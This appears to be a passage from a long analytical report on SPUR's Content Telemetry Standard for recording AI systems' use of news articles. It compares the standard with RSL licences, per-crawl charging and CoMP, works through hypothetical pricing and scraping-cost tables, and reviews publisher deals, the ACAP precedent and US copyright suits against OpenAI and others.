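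Requiring a report doesn't create a duty to pay. The specification's SPUR example permits grounding and requires reports but contains no payment terms, and under RSL's rules a licence without payment terms is free. A newspaper that copied the example word for word would therefore receive a record of every grounding but no payment.

RSL has a second kind of reporting requirement, "audit", for periodic or total figures. If a licence includes both kinds, the AI company must satisfy both. If the newspaper received 2,950 grounded events during a month and the company reported a monthly total of 3,000, the newspaper would know that 50 had not arrived. The total wouldn't include uses that the company's software never recorded.

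Publishers also need to allow for delay when they change their terms. Unless the licence sets a different period, an AI company can rely on its copy of the licence for 30 days before checking for a new version. A newspaper that raised its price on the morning of an election might not get the new rate until weeks later.

Version 1.0 of the standard seems not to have changed this arrangement. Abu-Fadel writes that SPUR's telemetry can work with or without licensing protocols, and the changes she and Sweeting describe don't affect the "Compliant" tier or the settings a licence can contain. RSL's specification is dated 10 December 2025, before SPUR existed, so the committee must have added the SPUR example later. The example uses the same setting names as the June profile. The June terms are therefore the best available guide, although SPUR may have revised details of the profile when it released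 version 1.0.

### What the other schemes do

Websites have used robots.txt since the 1990s. A publisher uses this file to list crawlers by name and state which parts of the site each may visit, though not all crawlers comply. Because the publisher has to know the names, the IPTC added a chapter of suggested entries to its opt-out guidance. A basic robots.txt rule covers only the crawler's visit and doesn't control what the crawler's operator does with the page afterwards. If a company uses one crawler for both its search engine and its chatbot, a newspaper can't use such a rule to stay in the search results but out of the chatbot's answers.

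RSL lets the newspaper state that distinction, because it has separate codes for search, AI indexing, grounding and training. The newspaper can also state a price and how to pay it. The options include a one-off purchase, a subscription, a payment for each crawl and a payment for each "use", meaning each time the content contributes to an AI-generated output. That definition doesn't settle the dispute about articles that a system loads but doesn't draw on, but a licence could do so by counting each grounded event as one use. Because narrower terms override broader ones, a newspaper could also charge more for its investigations than for the rest of its site.

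The RSL Collective, the non-profit that maintains the format, also wants to sell licences on behalf of many publishers. An AI company would make a single deal, and the collective would pass the revenue on to publishers, one of its representatives explained in WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026). On its website, the collective promises royalties each time an AI system uses a publisher's content to generate an output. In its *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament, the collective counted more than 1,500 publishers, brands, technology companies and standards bodies among RSL's supporters.

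SPUR has declined this role, since its members make their own deals. The collective would still need something like SPUR's record to calculate and divide the royalties. It could also use the record to share out a fixed sum. If an AI company paid $1 million into a pool and the pool's publishers had 3 million groundings between them, a newspaper with 3,000 groundings would get $1,000. The company would gain nothing by undercounting, because it would pay $1 million whatever the total. But each publisher could get a larger share by inflating its own count.

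Cloudflare introduced charging per crawl in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can respond with the web's "402 Payment Required" code and a price, and release the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. This lets publishers withhold an article until the company pays, which SPUR's standard can't do. RSL has optional add-ons for encrypting content and authorising crawlers, but a site can adopt RSL without them.

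Setting a price for access to an article doesn't settle what the buyer may do with it. Amazon offers a similar service, and Amazon Web Services' *Communicating license terms to AI agents* explains that the service "tells agents how much to pay but not what they're allowed to do". Amazon suggests adding an RSL licence to state the permitted uses. One method it suggests is to send a link to the licence with each page, but this doesn't cover the message that asks for payment. An agent could therefore receive the price before the terms, unless it had already found the licence in robots.txt.

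IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has a scheme called Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP). It began as a plan to help publishers control AI crawling and get paid for it, with roughly a dozen publishers involved, according to Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab pitches plan to help publishers gain control*. MediaPost's *The New Deal* describes several ways to charge under CoMP, including per crawl and by outcome. According to Digiday's account of SPUR, CoMP applies mainly before the crawl, to manage bots and charge them, while SPUR applies after the AI company has taken in the content.

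| Scheme | Permission | Record of use | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks crawlers to enter or stay out | No | No | No |
| RSL | States permitted uses | Can require one | Can state one | Can name a method |
| RSL Collective | Licenses many publishers' work together | Needs one | Royalty for each output | Collects and distributes |
| CoMP | Controls access before the crawl | Mainly of crawls | Supports several models | Supports charging |
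| Charging per crawl | Admits crawlers that pay | Of requests only | Per request | Collects |
| Content Telemetry Standard | No | Yes, at up to five steps | No | No |

A publisher could use most of these together. It might put its terms in an RSL file, block crawlers that don't accept them, require SPUR's reports and send the invoices itself.

### One month under four kinds of charge

In a hypothetical month, an AI system retrieves a newspaper's articles 10,000 times, grounds answers in them 3,000 times and cites them 900 times. Readers click through 40 times. Suppose the two sides expected these figures and chose prices that would each bring in $900. The table shows what happens when the figures change.

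| Basis of payment | Price | Month as expected | Retrievals halve | Citations halve | Every count doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $900 | $900 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Per retrieval | 9 cents | $900 | $450 | $900 | $1,800 |
| Per grounding | 30 cents | $900 | $900 | $900 | $1,800 |
| Per citation | $1 | $900 | $900 | $450 | $1,800 |

The newspaper gets too few clicks to base a price on them. There is one click for every 75 groundings, or 40 in all. If each visit earned five cents from advertising, the total would be $2. To reach $900, the newspaper would have to charge $22.50 a click.

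**A flat fee** protects the newspaper when use falls and the AI company when use grows. AI use of news has been growing, which favours the company. Neither side needs a usage count to work out the bill, and the company has no reason to ration articles because extra use costs it nothing. The count matters at renewal, because a newspaper without usage data can't easily argue for a higher fee, and a company whose use has doubled would rather not disclose it.

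A charge per retrieval makes the company pay for about 7,000 articles that never reached an answer. This gives it a good reason to search more selectively, which saves money without changing what readers see. It may also stop looking at small newspapers whose articles it rarely uses. The newspaper could split long articles over several pages or keep changing a story slightly so that crawlers return.

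The charge also depends on what counts as a retrieval. If 8,000 of the 10,000 came from stored copies, a charge per crawl would bring in $180 for the other 2,000, while a charge on SPUR's retrieved events would still bring in $900. The newspaper could check only the $180 against its server log.

A charge per grounding follows the use of the journalism most closely. Halving the number of retrievals or citations doesn't change the bill if the system draws on the same number of articles. The company could save money by loading three articles for each answer instead of six, which might make its answers worse. It could also underreport groundings with little risk that the newspaper would notice. The newspaper would be tempted to publish broad round-up pages that match as many questions as possible.

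Charging per citation makes the reports easier to check, because anyone can see a citation and a newspaper can test the reports by asking the chatbot questions. But the company could halve its bill by naming the newspaper half as often while using its work as much as before, and the 2,100 groundings without a citation would earn nothing. Well-known newspapers would probably do better than the rest. One with 1,500 groundings and 1,200 citations would earn $450 under the charge per grounding and $1,200 under the charge per citation. A news agency could easily earn less under the charge per citation, if chatbots credited the newspapers that published its stories.

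A better design would charge for each grounding and give a discount for those with a citation. At 33 cents without a citation and 23 cents with one, the month still comes to $900: $693 for the 2,100 uncited groundings and $207 for the other 900. The company would save ten cents each time it added a citation, so it might add some that weren't warranted. The discount should therefore apply only where the cited article supports the sentence. The licence would also have to require the "attribution" conformance level, which covers citations.

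A fixed fee plus a smaller charge for use would suit the current market. Langer calls telemetry "directional intelligence, not invoice-grade truth" until someone verifies it. Suppose the newspaper charged $600 a month plus ten cents a grounding, which also comes to $900. If the company left 40% of groundings out of its reports, the newspaper would lose $120, compared with $360 at 30 cents each. The newspaper would still share in any growth, because the bill would rise to $1,200 if groundings doubled.

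### Why the count alone can't set the price

The newspaper would probably earn less than $10,800, which is last year's 36,000 groundings multiplied by 30 cents. The company paid nothing extra for each article it loaded last year, and it would load fewer at 30 cents each. If groundings fell by 40%, the newspaper would earn $6,480.

How far they fell would depend on what else the company could use. Hundreds of websites report the result of a Senate race, and many of them may charge less or nothing. Even AP's own stories may be available elsewhere, because an AI system that can't get one cheaply from AP may find the same text on a customer's site. An investigation that nobody else has published is much harder to replace. A story about the Senate result and the investigation could therefore have the same number of grounded events but be worth very different amounts.

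The record still helps in finding those prices. A newspaper could raise its charge for court reporting and see whether groundings fell, or compare how heavily different AI companies use its archive before negotiating with each.

### How publishers are paid now

Most publicly known deals between news publishers and AI companies involve a fixed sum or a guaranteed minimum. The Financial Times signed with OpenAI in April 2024, and neither side published the fee. Buttle, who was heavily involved in that deal, told Langer that it and the other early agreements were not based on usage data.

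A few figures have leaked from other deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. These sums can't be converted into a price per answer, because no one has published how often the AI systems used the articles. The deals also cover different rights, and may include training as well as retrieval.

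Le Monde, whose chief executive questioned the value of joining SPUR, has guaranteed-minimum deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. Buttle told Langer that Le Monde's arrangement is "basically a risk mitigation deal from the other side", in which an AI company pays a publisher that might otherwise sue. If he is right, these fees depend more on the threat of a lawsuit than on how much AI systems use a publisher's work, and a small newspaper would get little even if they used it heavily. Buttle has an interest in saying this, and a company might also prefer a fixed fee because it is simple and predictable. He doesn't advise publishers to refuse the money.

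Payment by use already exists in business information. Factiva, the Dow Jones news database, licenses thousands of publishers' work to corporate customers and has been seeking usage-based royalties when those customers feed articles to their private AI models, according to Digiday. Factiva supplies the articles itself, so it starts with a better record of their use than a newspaper whose pages are open to any crawler.

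Microsoft is trying something similar for a wider market. Its Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, lets publishers set the terms on which AI developers can license articles for grounding. Publishers are paid according to use and receive usage reports. AP was among the publishers that helped to design the marketplace. Microsoft gave no prices. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., had earlier contrasted his company's "a la carte" arrangement with Microsoft and its "all-you-can-eat" deal with OpenAI. Microsoft runs the marketplace and also buys from it, with Copilot as the first buyer, so a publisher would have good reason to want usage reports in a format that Microsoft didn't design.

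Payment by use may take time to produce much income. Cosmin Ene, who argues for it, told Langer in July that he expected no meaningful income for 12 to 24 months. Buttle would not give a forecast.

Abu-Fadel reports that Google is testing payments to publishers for their contributions to AI answers. The test is separate from SPUR, and the telemetry standard doesn't verify the payouts. Abu-Fadel gives no rates and doesn't define a contribution, and the definition could matter as much as the rate. In the invented month, a contribution might mean each of the 3,000 groundings or each of the 900 citations. A newspaper that received $900 couldn't tell whether the rate was 30 cents or a dollar without knowing which count Google had used.

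## Whether AI companies will agree to report

Google is free to choose its own definition of a contribution to an AI answer. AI companies can also ignore the Content Telemetry Standard, and Abu-Fadel noted on 13 October that Reuters had reported no commitment from any of them.

SPUR therefore needs to give companies a reason to volunteer. It hasn't published a formal argument, but its statements and Buttle's interviews imply a chain of four claims:

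1. AI companies need current, reliable journalism.
2. Publishers can make taking it without a licence more expensive than licensing it.
3. Enough publishers will act together.
4. Publishers will then be able to make usage reports a condition of access.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had a 70% chance of being true given that the ones above it were, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The claims may also hold for some kinds of journalism and some AI companies but not others.

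### How much AI companies need the news

Publishers are sure that AI products need journalism. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen of The New York Times called good journalism crucial to "the functioning of AI products and experiences", in a statement that Tobitt quotes. The figures behind such statements are weak. Twipe, a technology supplier to newspapers, says that over 30% of information queries in AI models "are attributed to news content", but doesn't define an information query. A 2025 Reuters Institute survey in six countries found that only a small minority of people asked chatbots about the news. Both findings could be true, since someone who asks whether a city is safe to visit isn't looking for news but may get an answer that depends on it.

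Madhav Chinnappa spent over a decade at Google and led its work with the news industry. On the day SPUR launched, he told a webinar that news "is not a revenue driver" for the platforms and is therefore well down their list of priorities (Veseling and Arnould, 2026, *‘We don’t want to sleepwalk into this,’ says NATO for News advocate*). He has no obvious reason to play down the value of news, because he advises Mediahuis, one of SPUR's founding members, and wants publishers to bargain collectively.

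Google, Apple and Anthropic have all bought news or election data from AP, so they evidently need some of it, but they may not need every publisher's work. Buttle himself told the Reuters Institute, in a personal capacity, that he expected AI systems supplied with licensed agency copy to meet much of the demand for straightforward reports of events. He advised publishers to produce more analysis, opinion and other "inherently human content".

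SPUR's claim is therefore strongest for agencies with fast, broad coverage and newspapers with exclusive investigations, and weakest for newspapers whose stories largely match other outlets' on most days. AP's membership in SPUR gives the coalition more leverage, but AI companies that buy AP's feeds depend less on the other members.

### Whether scraping can cost more than a licence

A publisher can make unlicensed copying harder or riskier with technical blocks, bad publicity or a lawsuit. Some SPUR members are trying to scrape their own sites to find out which protections work. According to ima.press, SPUR has finished its first round of these tests and planned to send members a report on the main trends, with recommendations. Buttle told Digiday that a public version would follow. Small publishers could benefit most, because they can't easily afford such tests, but it would have to stay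 general to avoid helping scrapers.

Blocking AI crawlers has become easier. Digiday wrote in a separate article that publishers were almost defenceless until recently, because most crawlers ignored robots.txt. Delivery networks such as Cloudflare now stop many bots before they reach a publisher's site. Google is harder to block without losing search traffic, because its AI and search crawlers overlap.

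Blocks also push demand towards third parties. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) cites an estimate by the media consultant Matthew Scott Goldstein that scrapers and brokers make up a $1 billion industry. Goldstein took the data from a company called Mordor, and the estimate doesn't separate news from other material. Some scrapers pose as human visitors and others as a Google bot. The delivery network Fastly found that bots account for 49% of website traffic, and that 99% of the bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. Fastly sells protection against bots, and a bot can be unverifiable without working for an AI company, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how much scraping feeds AI answers.

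A hypothetical calculation gives an idea of how good the blocks would have to be. Suppose each attempt to scrape an article costs a tenth of a cent, and the site blocks a share b of attempts. If attempts are independent, the scraper needs 1/(1 − b) of them on average to get one copy. If that copy then serves k answers, the cost per answer in cents is

0.1 ÷ ((1 − b) × k).

The alternative is a licence at 30 cents a grounding, the rate in the earlier example.

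| Share of attempts blocked | Cost of one copy | Cost per answer if the copy serves 1 answer | Cost per answer if the copy serves 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.001 cents |
| 90% | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0.01 cents |
| 99% | 10 cents | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 99.9% | $1 | $1 | 1 cent |

Scraping costs more than the licence only if the site blocks 99.9% of attempts and the scraper uses each copy once. A service that sells the same copy to many customers spreads the cost further. AP is in a worse position than the table shows, because a scraper needs to get past only the least protected of the sites that publish an AP story.

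Blocks do more damage by delaying scrapers. If 99% of attempts are blocked, a scraper needs a hundred attempts on average to get through, and a chatbot can't keep a user waiting that long. Blocks should therefore work best for breaking news, in the minutes before anyone has a stored copy.

Legal risk could make up the rest of the difference. If an AI company faced a one-in-ten chance of owing $3 for each unlicensed use, its expected cost per use would rise by 30 cents. Buttle told Langer that a US precedent against unlicensed retrieval would probably "force a licensing market into existence". He didn't predict when a court might set one. Without such a ruling, publishers can make scraping slower and less reliable, but for most stories they probably can't make it cost more than a licence.

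### Dreyfus's objection

Le Monde already has paid deals with three AI companies. Langer reported that its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked at the Marseille congress in June why his company should join a coalition to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". Dreyfus also thought collective bargaining moved too slowly, Rahim (2026) reports in *Same Diagnosis, Seven Different Cures*. Moments after he explained why he wasn't joining, the congress organisers announced a partnership with SPUR and 30 new members.

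Buttle debated this with Dreyfus on stage. In his reply to Langer, he said the AI companies were paying Le Monde to reduce their legal risk. He said they would use its content whether or not it signed, so the deal gave it only "the illusion of control". He added that a publisher could take the money and still join the coalition, as the Guardian and the Financial Times had done.

The claim about control is a problem for SPUR. If AI companies will use Le Monde's articles regardless, then publishers can't yet withhold anything, so they can't make reports a condition of access. Buttle's argument requires that AI companies can do this now but won't be able to in the market SPUR hopes to create. The claim also understates the value of Le Monde's contract, which gives it income today and terms it can enforce.

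His point about combining the two is sound, but existing deals reduce the pressure that members can apply. OpenAI can use the Financial Times' articles under a 2024 agreement, so the newspaper may have to wait for a renewal before it can insist on usage reports. The largest publishers have the most bargaining power but are also the most likely to have such deals.

Dreyfus could be right about Le Monde's interests even if SPUR succeeds. If usage reports became normal, Le Monde could ask for them at its next renewal without having paid SPUR a fee. But SPUR would be in danger if too many publishers made the same calculation.

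AI companies can encourage publishers to negotiate separately. Chinnappa told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signed a few more. In the webinar, he described one deal per country as a divide-and-conquer tactic. This approach gives the leading newspaper in each country a good reason to negotiate before its rivals do.

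### Whether publishers will hold together

The usual argument for a coalition is that no single publisher can make OpenAI or Google accept its terms. Digiday explains that dozens might succeed if they moved together on blocks, telemetry and licences. Scott Messer, a media consultant, told Digiday that "a divided set of publishers" could not win, and that the best tactic was to steadily increase pressure from all sides. At the Marseille congress, A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, described the profession as "too fragmented" in the face of abuses by AI companies (*New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*).

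Rivals have recently cooperated more than usual. In a CJR column, a non-executive director of the Guardian's parent company called friendly relations between news companies "a rare thing" and noted that the Guardian and the Telegraph are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. In October, chief executives and editors from competing UK titles jointly asked the prime minister to back a bill on AI transparency (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). But publishers could sign that letter without giving up the income they would lose by refusing a payment from OpenAI.

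Since 2021 a collective management organisation, DPCMO, has represented almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, and it negotiates for all of its members at once. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts they show in search results. Neither DPCMO nor any individual Danish news organisation has signed a deal with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google didn't dispute training on Danish content but wouldn't pay for it. DPCMO sued OpenAI in February 2026.

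The Danish case shows that publishers can stay united for years and still fail to get a deal. But it is an imperfect test of SPUR's plan, because the lawsuit concerns training that OpenAI allegedly did up to the summer of 2024, and publishers can't withhold articles that a company has already used. Denmark is also a small market. AI companies would find it harder to do without a coalition with members in more than 20 countries, although keeping one that large together would also be more difficult.

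Publishers' record in advertising is discouraging. When software took over the buying and selling of advertising space, they failed to stop their space becoming a commodity. They formed alliances to sell it together, but these became one sales channel among dozens. Alessandro De Zanche, who described this history to Digiday, based his case for SPUR partly on its focus on permission. He also pointed out that advertising technology staff made the earlier mistakes, whereas lawyers, editors and chief executives are handling AI. He argued that publishers are now selling accuracy and reliability, because AI companies already have volume.

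An AI company that needs permission can still turn to a publisher that grants it without asking for reports, just as advertisers could get similar space elsewhere. If nine newspapers cover a council's budget and eight insist on telemetry, the ninth can supply the story. De Zanche's point about what publishers are selling is a better answer than permission, but it applies mainly to journalism that has no close substitute.

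SPUR's members haven't publicly promised to refuse deals with AI companies that won't report. They still make their own deals, as Stanciuc notes, and can leave telemetry out of them. A joint refusal would be difficult to organise because an agreement among competitors not to deal with a customer can break competition law. SPUR's growing membership therefore suggests that publishers want the standard, but it is weaker evidence that they will give up money to get it.

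### ACAP and the DVD

Publishers have tried before to set rules for automated access to their sites. In 2006 the World Association of Newspapers and two other publishers' bodies began work on the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP), and released version 1.0 in November 2007. ACAP extended robots.txt so that a newspaper could also state how long a search engine could keep a copy of a page, or the maximum length of an extract it could show. Publishers asked search engines to follow these instructions, but ACAP did not require search engines to report what they did.

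The major search engines never adopted ACAP. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said in 2008 that it didn't fit the way Google's systems worked, although Google had people discussing changes with ACAP's designers. Another Google executive said that robots.txt already met most publishers' needs. Publishers had no good way to insist, because a newspaper that shut Google out would lose the readers Google sent.

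Google provided one of the controls in 2019, after publishers had waited twelve years for it and as France prepared to apply new EU copyright rules. The control is a tag, in Google's own format, that lets a site limit the length of extracts from its pages.

Some conditions are better for SPUR than they were for ACAP. A newspaper loses much less by shutting out a chatbot than it would have lost by shutting out Google in 2008. The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026) reports Sulzberger's figure that rival AI models send 96% less traffic to publishers than a Google search. Delivery networks can enforce a publisher's decision to shut out an AI company, which ACAP couldn't do, and AI companies already pay for some news. But SPUR asks for more than ACAP did. A search engine could have followed ACAP by changing how it handled a page, whereas an AI company would have to keep sending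 data that could increase its bills. Publishers also still depend on Google for search traffic, so Google can refuse to report for much the same reasons as before.

RSL, the format for licence terms, is a more recent parallel. By early 2026 it had technical support from Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, but Langer wrote that none of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta had committed to honouring it. Intermediaries were also the first to support SPUR's standard.

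Paul Sweeting's comparison with the DVD is more encouraging in one respect. Hackers soon broke the encryption and people copied films, but Sweeting points out that the format still made Hollywood a great deal of money, because discs worked in any player and shops everywhere could sell them. A licensing system can therefore survive some copying if the licensed product is easier to use. For an AI company, an easier product could be a fast, clean feed with no failed requests.

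The comparison is less favourable on timing. The studios and the hardware makers developed and launched the DVD together, so no manufacturer had a successful player on sale that worked without a licence. AI companies already have products that use news, and hundreds of millions of users like those products. Sweeting, who was sceptical of SPUR in March, now credits it with "undeniable progress" but asks whether its efforts are too little, too late.

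### Where reports could become a condition

Buttle's commercial argument starts from his view that usage will become the market's basic unit. He told Langer in an interview that an AI company that won't send usage data would then probably lose access to "the most valuable IP on the internet". His prediction depends on publishers being able to withhold that material.

They can do so most easily when they supply something that a scraper can't get from a public page. Chinnappa argues for selling "access, not copyright", meaning a paid connection that delivers content directly to an AI company's software. He gave Google's deal with Reddit and Wikipedia's deals as examples, according to Veseling and Arnould. He wants a product that AI companies would choose to pay for.

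The Audiencers similarly distinguishes a product partnership from a "defensive payout". A company that pays to avoid a lawsuit has what it wants once the contract is signed, so it has little reason to accept reporting duties. But if a company depends on a feed of election results, the supplier can attach conditions and enforce them by cutting off the feed.

AP already sells feeds to AI companies, so it could write the standard into its next contract or renewal. If a customer accepted, other agencies and publishers could point to the agreement in their own negotiations. If AP couldn't get the term accepted despite its long experience of licensing, a regional newspaper would have little chance.

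### Who has committed so far

The firms that have said they will use the standard all work between publishers and AI companies.

| Organisation | Known contact with SPUR | Position on using the standard |
|---|---|---|
| TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS | Discussions with SPUR and its members | Plan to build it into their products |
| Microsoft | Attended a London workshop on the draft; invited to the advisory board | No commitment reported |
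| Google | Talks; invited to the advisory board | No commitment reported |
| OpenAI | Talks; invited to the advisory board | No commitment reported |
| Anthropic | Talks; invited to the advisory board | No commitment reported |
| Meta | Invited to the advisory board | No commitment reported |
| Mistral and Cloudflare | Talks | No commitment reported |
| Fastly | Talks; attended the London workshop | No commitment reported |

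Buttle told Langer that SPUR had deliberately started with the intermediaries and would turn to the AI companies next. Intermediaries can often report retrieved events themselves, but not grounded ones.

SPUR plans to involve AI companies through its Licensing Advisory Board. It wants the board to include organisations that build or own the infrastructure between publishers and AI systems, and those that license journalism or plan to, according to the announcement Sweeting quotes. Springer expected the board to have about 20 members, all invited, and to first meet in October. None of the five AI companies invited had confirmed by early October, Abu-Fadel reported. Joining the board wouldn't commit a company to the standard, and Google's earlier discussions about ACAP came to nothing.

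Public reports up to early December name no AI company that has taken a seat. SPUR plans pilots with technology and AI companies, but Springer didn't identify the participants, and no results have appeared.

The companies have given almost no reasons. Google told Digiday only that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations, and the other four didn't respond, according to Abu-Fadel. Springer said OpenAI knew about the standard but had not commented on it.

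OpenAI's public statements on related questions are more informative. At the Marseille congress, Varun Shetty, its vice-president of media partnerships, said the company had no plans "at this point" to share advertising revenue with publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). MediaPost's *OpenAI Exec Says Ad Revenue Won't Be Shared With Publishers* adds that he didn't see traffic as the "core value" for publishers in ChatGPT's search. OpenAI signs licences and has supported more than 160 newsrooms through training programmes and similar schemes, but it hasn't offered to tie payment to use, the main purpose of detailed usage reports.

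AI companies have several plausible reasons not to report. Reports would give publishers evidence for higher fees, and could reveal to competitors how a search system chooses its sources. They could also help publishers in court. OpenAI has around 20 licensing deals and faces a similar number of lawsuits, according to Tobitt, and the publishers suing it would want a record of every article it loaded. But courts can order a company to hand over its internal logs, which limits the legal risk the reports would add.

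Companies with large advertising businesses may be the first to agree. When IAB Tech Lab, the advertising standards body, held a workshop on its own plan for AI crawling, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta attended, but OpenAI and Perplexity didn't. Digiday attributed this to the first four companies' long-standing ties to publishers and the advertising industry. Those four are also used to shared rules for counting. Microsoft seems the most likely to agree, since it attended SPUR's workshop and runs a marketplace that already pays publishers based on use.

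### The companies' own usage reports

Microsoft is one of the three companies with their own usage reporting. In February 2026, it added a report to Bing Webmaster Tools, its free service for website owners. The report shows how often Copilot and Bing's AI answers cite a site's pages, which pages they cite, and some of the phrases the system searched for when it found them.

Google's equivalent service, Search Console, shows how often a site appears in Google's results and how often people click through. In 2025 Google counted appearances and clicks from its AI answers in the totals for ordinary search, so publishers couldn't separate them. OpenAI labels many of ChatGPT's links, which lets a publisher's analytics software recognise visits from the chatbot. In June OpenAI's dashboards for publishers were "still only on the list", according to Rahim, so any fuller reporting was very new when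 Springer mentioned it in October.

These tools cover parts of SPUR's list. Microsoft's counts resemble cited events, Google's resemble presented and engaged events, and OpenAI's label identifies clicks. None of the three counts articles that a system loads but doesn't credit, the use publishers find hardest to detect. Microsoft's marketplace may count these for its participants, because it pays them for grounding.

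The tools make SPUR's task harder because publishers can use them free and without a licence, and many small publishers may want nothing more. The companies can also tell publishers that a common standard is unnecessary, as Google did when it defended robots.txt against ACAP. But a company that already counts citations for every website can't easily argue that counting is technically impossible.

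A newspaper can't combine the results, though. If one company reports 4,000 citations in a month, another 9,000 appearances and a third 150 clicks, the newspaper can't tell which company relied on its journalism most, or which should pay most. An intermediary could convert the 4,000 citations into SPUR's format, but it couldn't work out how many groundings had no citation. It also couldn't split monthly totals into separate events that the newspaper could match to test questions. And a company that controls the format can change a definition or withdraw a report just before a licence comes up for renewal.

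A common format is therefore more useful to a publisher that deals with many AI companies. A newspaper with a single licence could specify the reports it needs in that contract and do without SPUR. AP sells to many AI companies and, without a common format, would have to reconcile a different set of figures for each one.

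## Whether law could require the reports

The law might require an AI company to report its use of articles if it won't do so voluntarily. A copyright ruling could make unlicensed use so expensive that companies would rather sign licences, and publishers could then make reporting a condition of those licences. A competition authority can order a dominant company to share data. Transparency rules could apply to every AI company, whether or not it is dominant or has a licence.

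### The copyright cases

David Buttle told Langer that a US ruling against unlicensed retrieval would create a licensing market. Whether courts rule that way depends on fair use, a US doctrine that lets a court excuse copying after weighing its purpose, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. As of 5 November, courts hadn't settled whether fair use covers AI training, an older question than retrieval, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

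The main test is The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, which the court has joined with suits by the Daily News, The Intercept, Ziff Davis and others. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and he had not decided by early November.

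In a brief of 23 October, the publishers argued that neither training nor grounding is fair use. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers say that a chatbot that delivers news has the same purpose as the newspaper it copied, that OpenAI and Microsoft took whole articles, and that the companies' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalise without news. They also deny that leaving pages open gave an implied licence, because they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

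The judge could treat training and grounding differently. On 29 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the judge agreed, chatbots that fetch pages would have to obey the pages' licences (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft, but its argument is about training, which it says shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The ruling Wikimedia wants would suit SPUR, whose five events start with retrieval and leave out training.

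USA Today's owner sued OpenAI on 8 October over the use of reporting from 19 publications (Goodman and Sonka, 2026, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*). It is seeking more than $250 million in damages (久遠, 2026, *「USA Today」運営元など19媒体、OpenAIを著作権侵害で提訴 損害賠償2億5000万ドル超を請求*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of articles and that its GPT-5.6 model reproduces them (PayAuthors, 2026, *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI*). A court could decide both allegations without ruling on whether a chatbot may fetch a story published that morning and paraphrase it.

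The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September over how their AI products operate as well as how they were trained. By then publishers had brought more than a dozen cases, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

A case against the AI developer Cohere may deal more directly with the use of articles in answers. In November 2025 a New York judge let publishers pursue a claim that Cohere's summaries could substitute for their articles. The two sides have since been exchanging evidence, and a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI, as Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports.

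The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled against a defunct start-up in a dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the ruling's reasoning to come up in AI cases almost immediately. Judge Stein's court in New York is in a different circuit, so he doesn't have to follow the ruling.

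### What a win for publishers would change

If the publishers won on grounding, US law would let the court award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or more for wilful infringement, provided the owner had registered the copyright in time. At the minimum rate, damages for 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion. But the publishers still have to persuade the judge that each article counts as a separate work. If he counted each edition as one work, and an edition held 100 articles, the minimum total would be $81 million.

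These awards also don't rise with the number of times an article is used. In the earlier comparison of scraping with a licence, a company had a one-in-ten chance of owing $3 for each use. If it instead has a one-in-ten chance of owing $750 for each article, its expected cost is $75 an article, the price of 250 groundings at 30 cents each. A licence would be cheaper for most articles, but a company might prefer to risk an award for the few that a chatbot uses thousands of times. An injunction, a court order to stop, would be a much stronger threat because the company couldn't pay and carry on.

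An AI company that lost in court would almost certainly appeal. It could still avoid licensing most publishers by buying a feed from an agency such as AP, dropping newspapers it could do without, or taking only the facts from their stories. If the publishers lost, their fees could fall, because AI companies would have less need to pay to avoid lawsuits.

The licensing market could also influence the ruling. In 1994 the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled that Texaco's scientists had no fair-use right to photocopy journal articles for their files, partly because publishers had already set up a workable way to license photocopies. By the same logic, licensing deals for grounding, and tools that make such deals easier, help publishers argue that unlicensed grounding costs them income. SPUR's work might contribute to the precedent that Buttle is waiting for.

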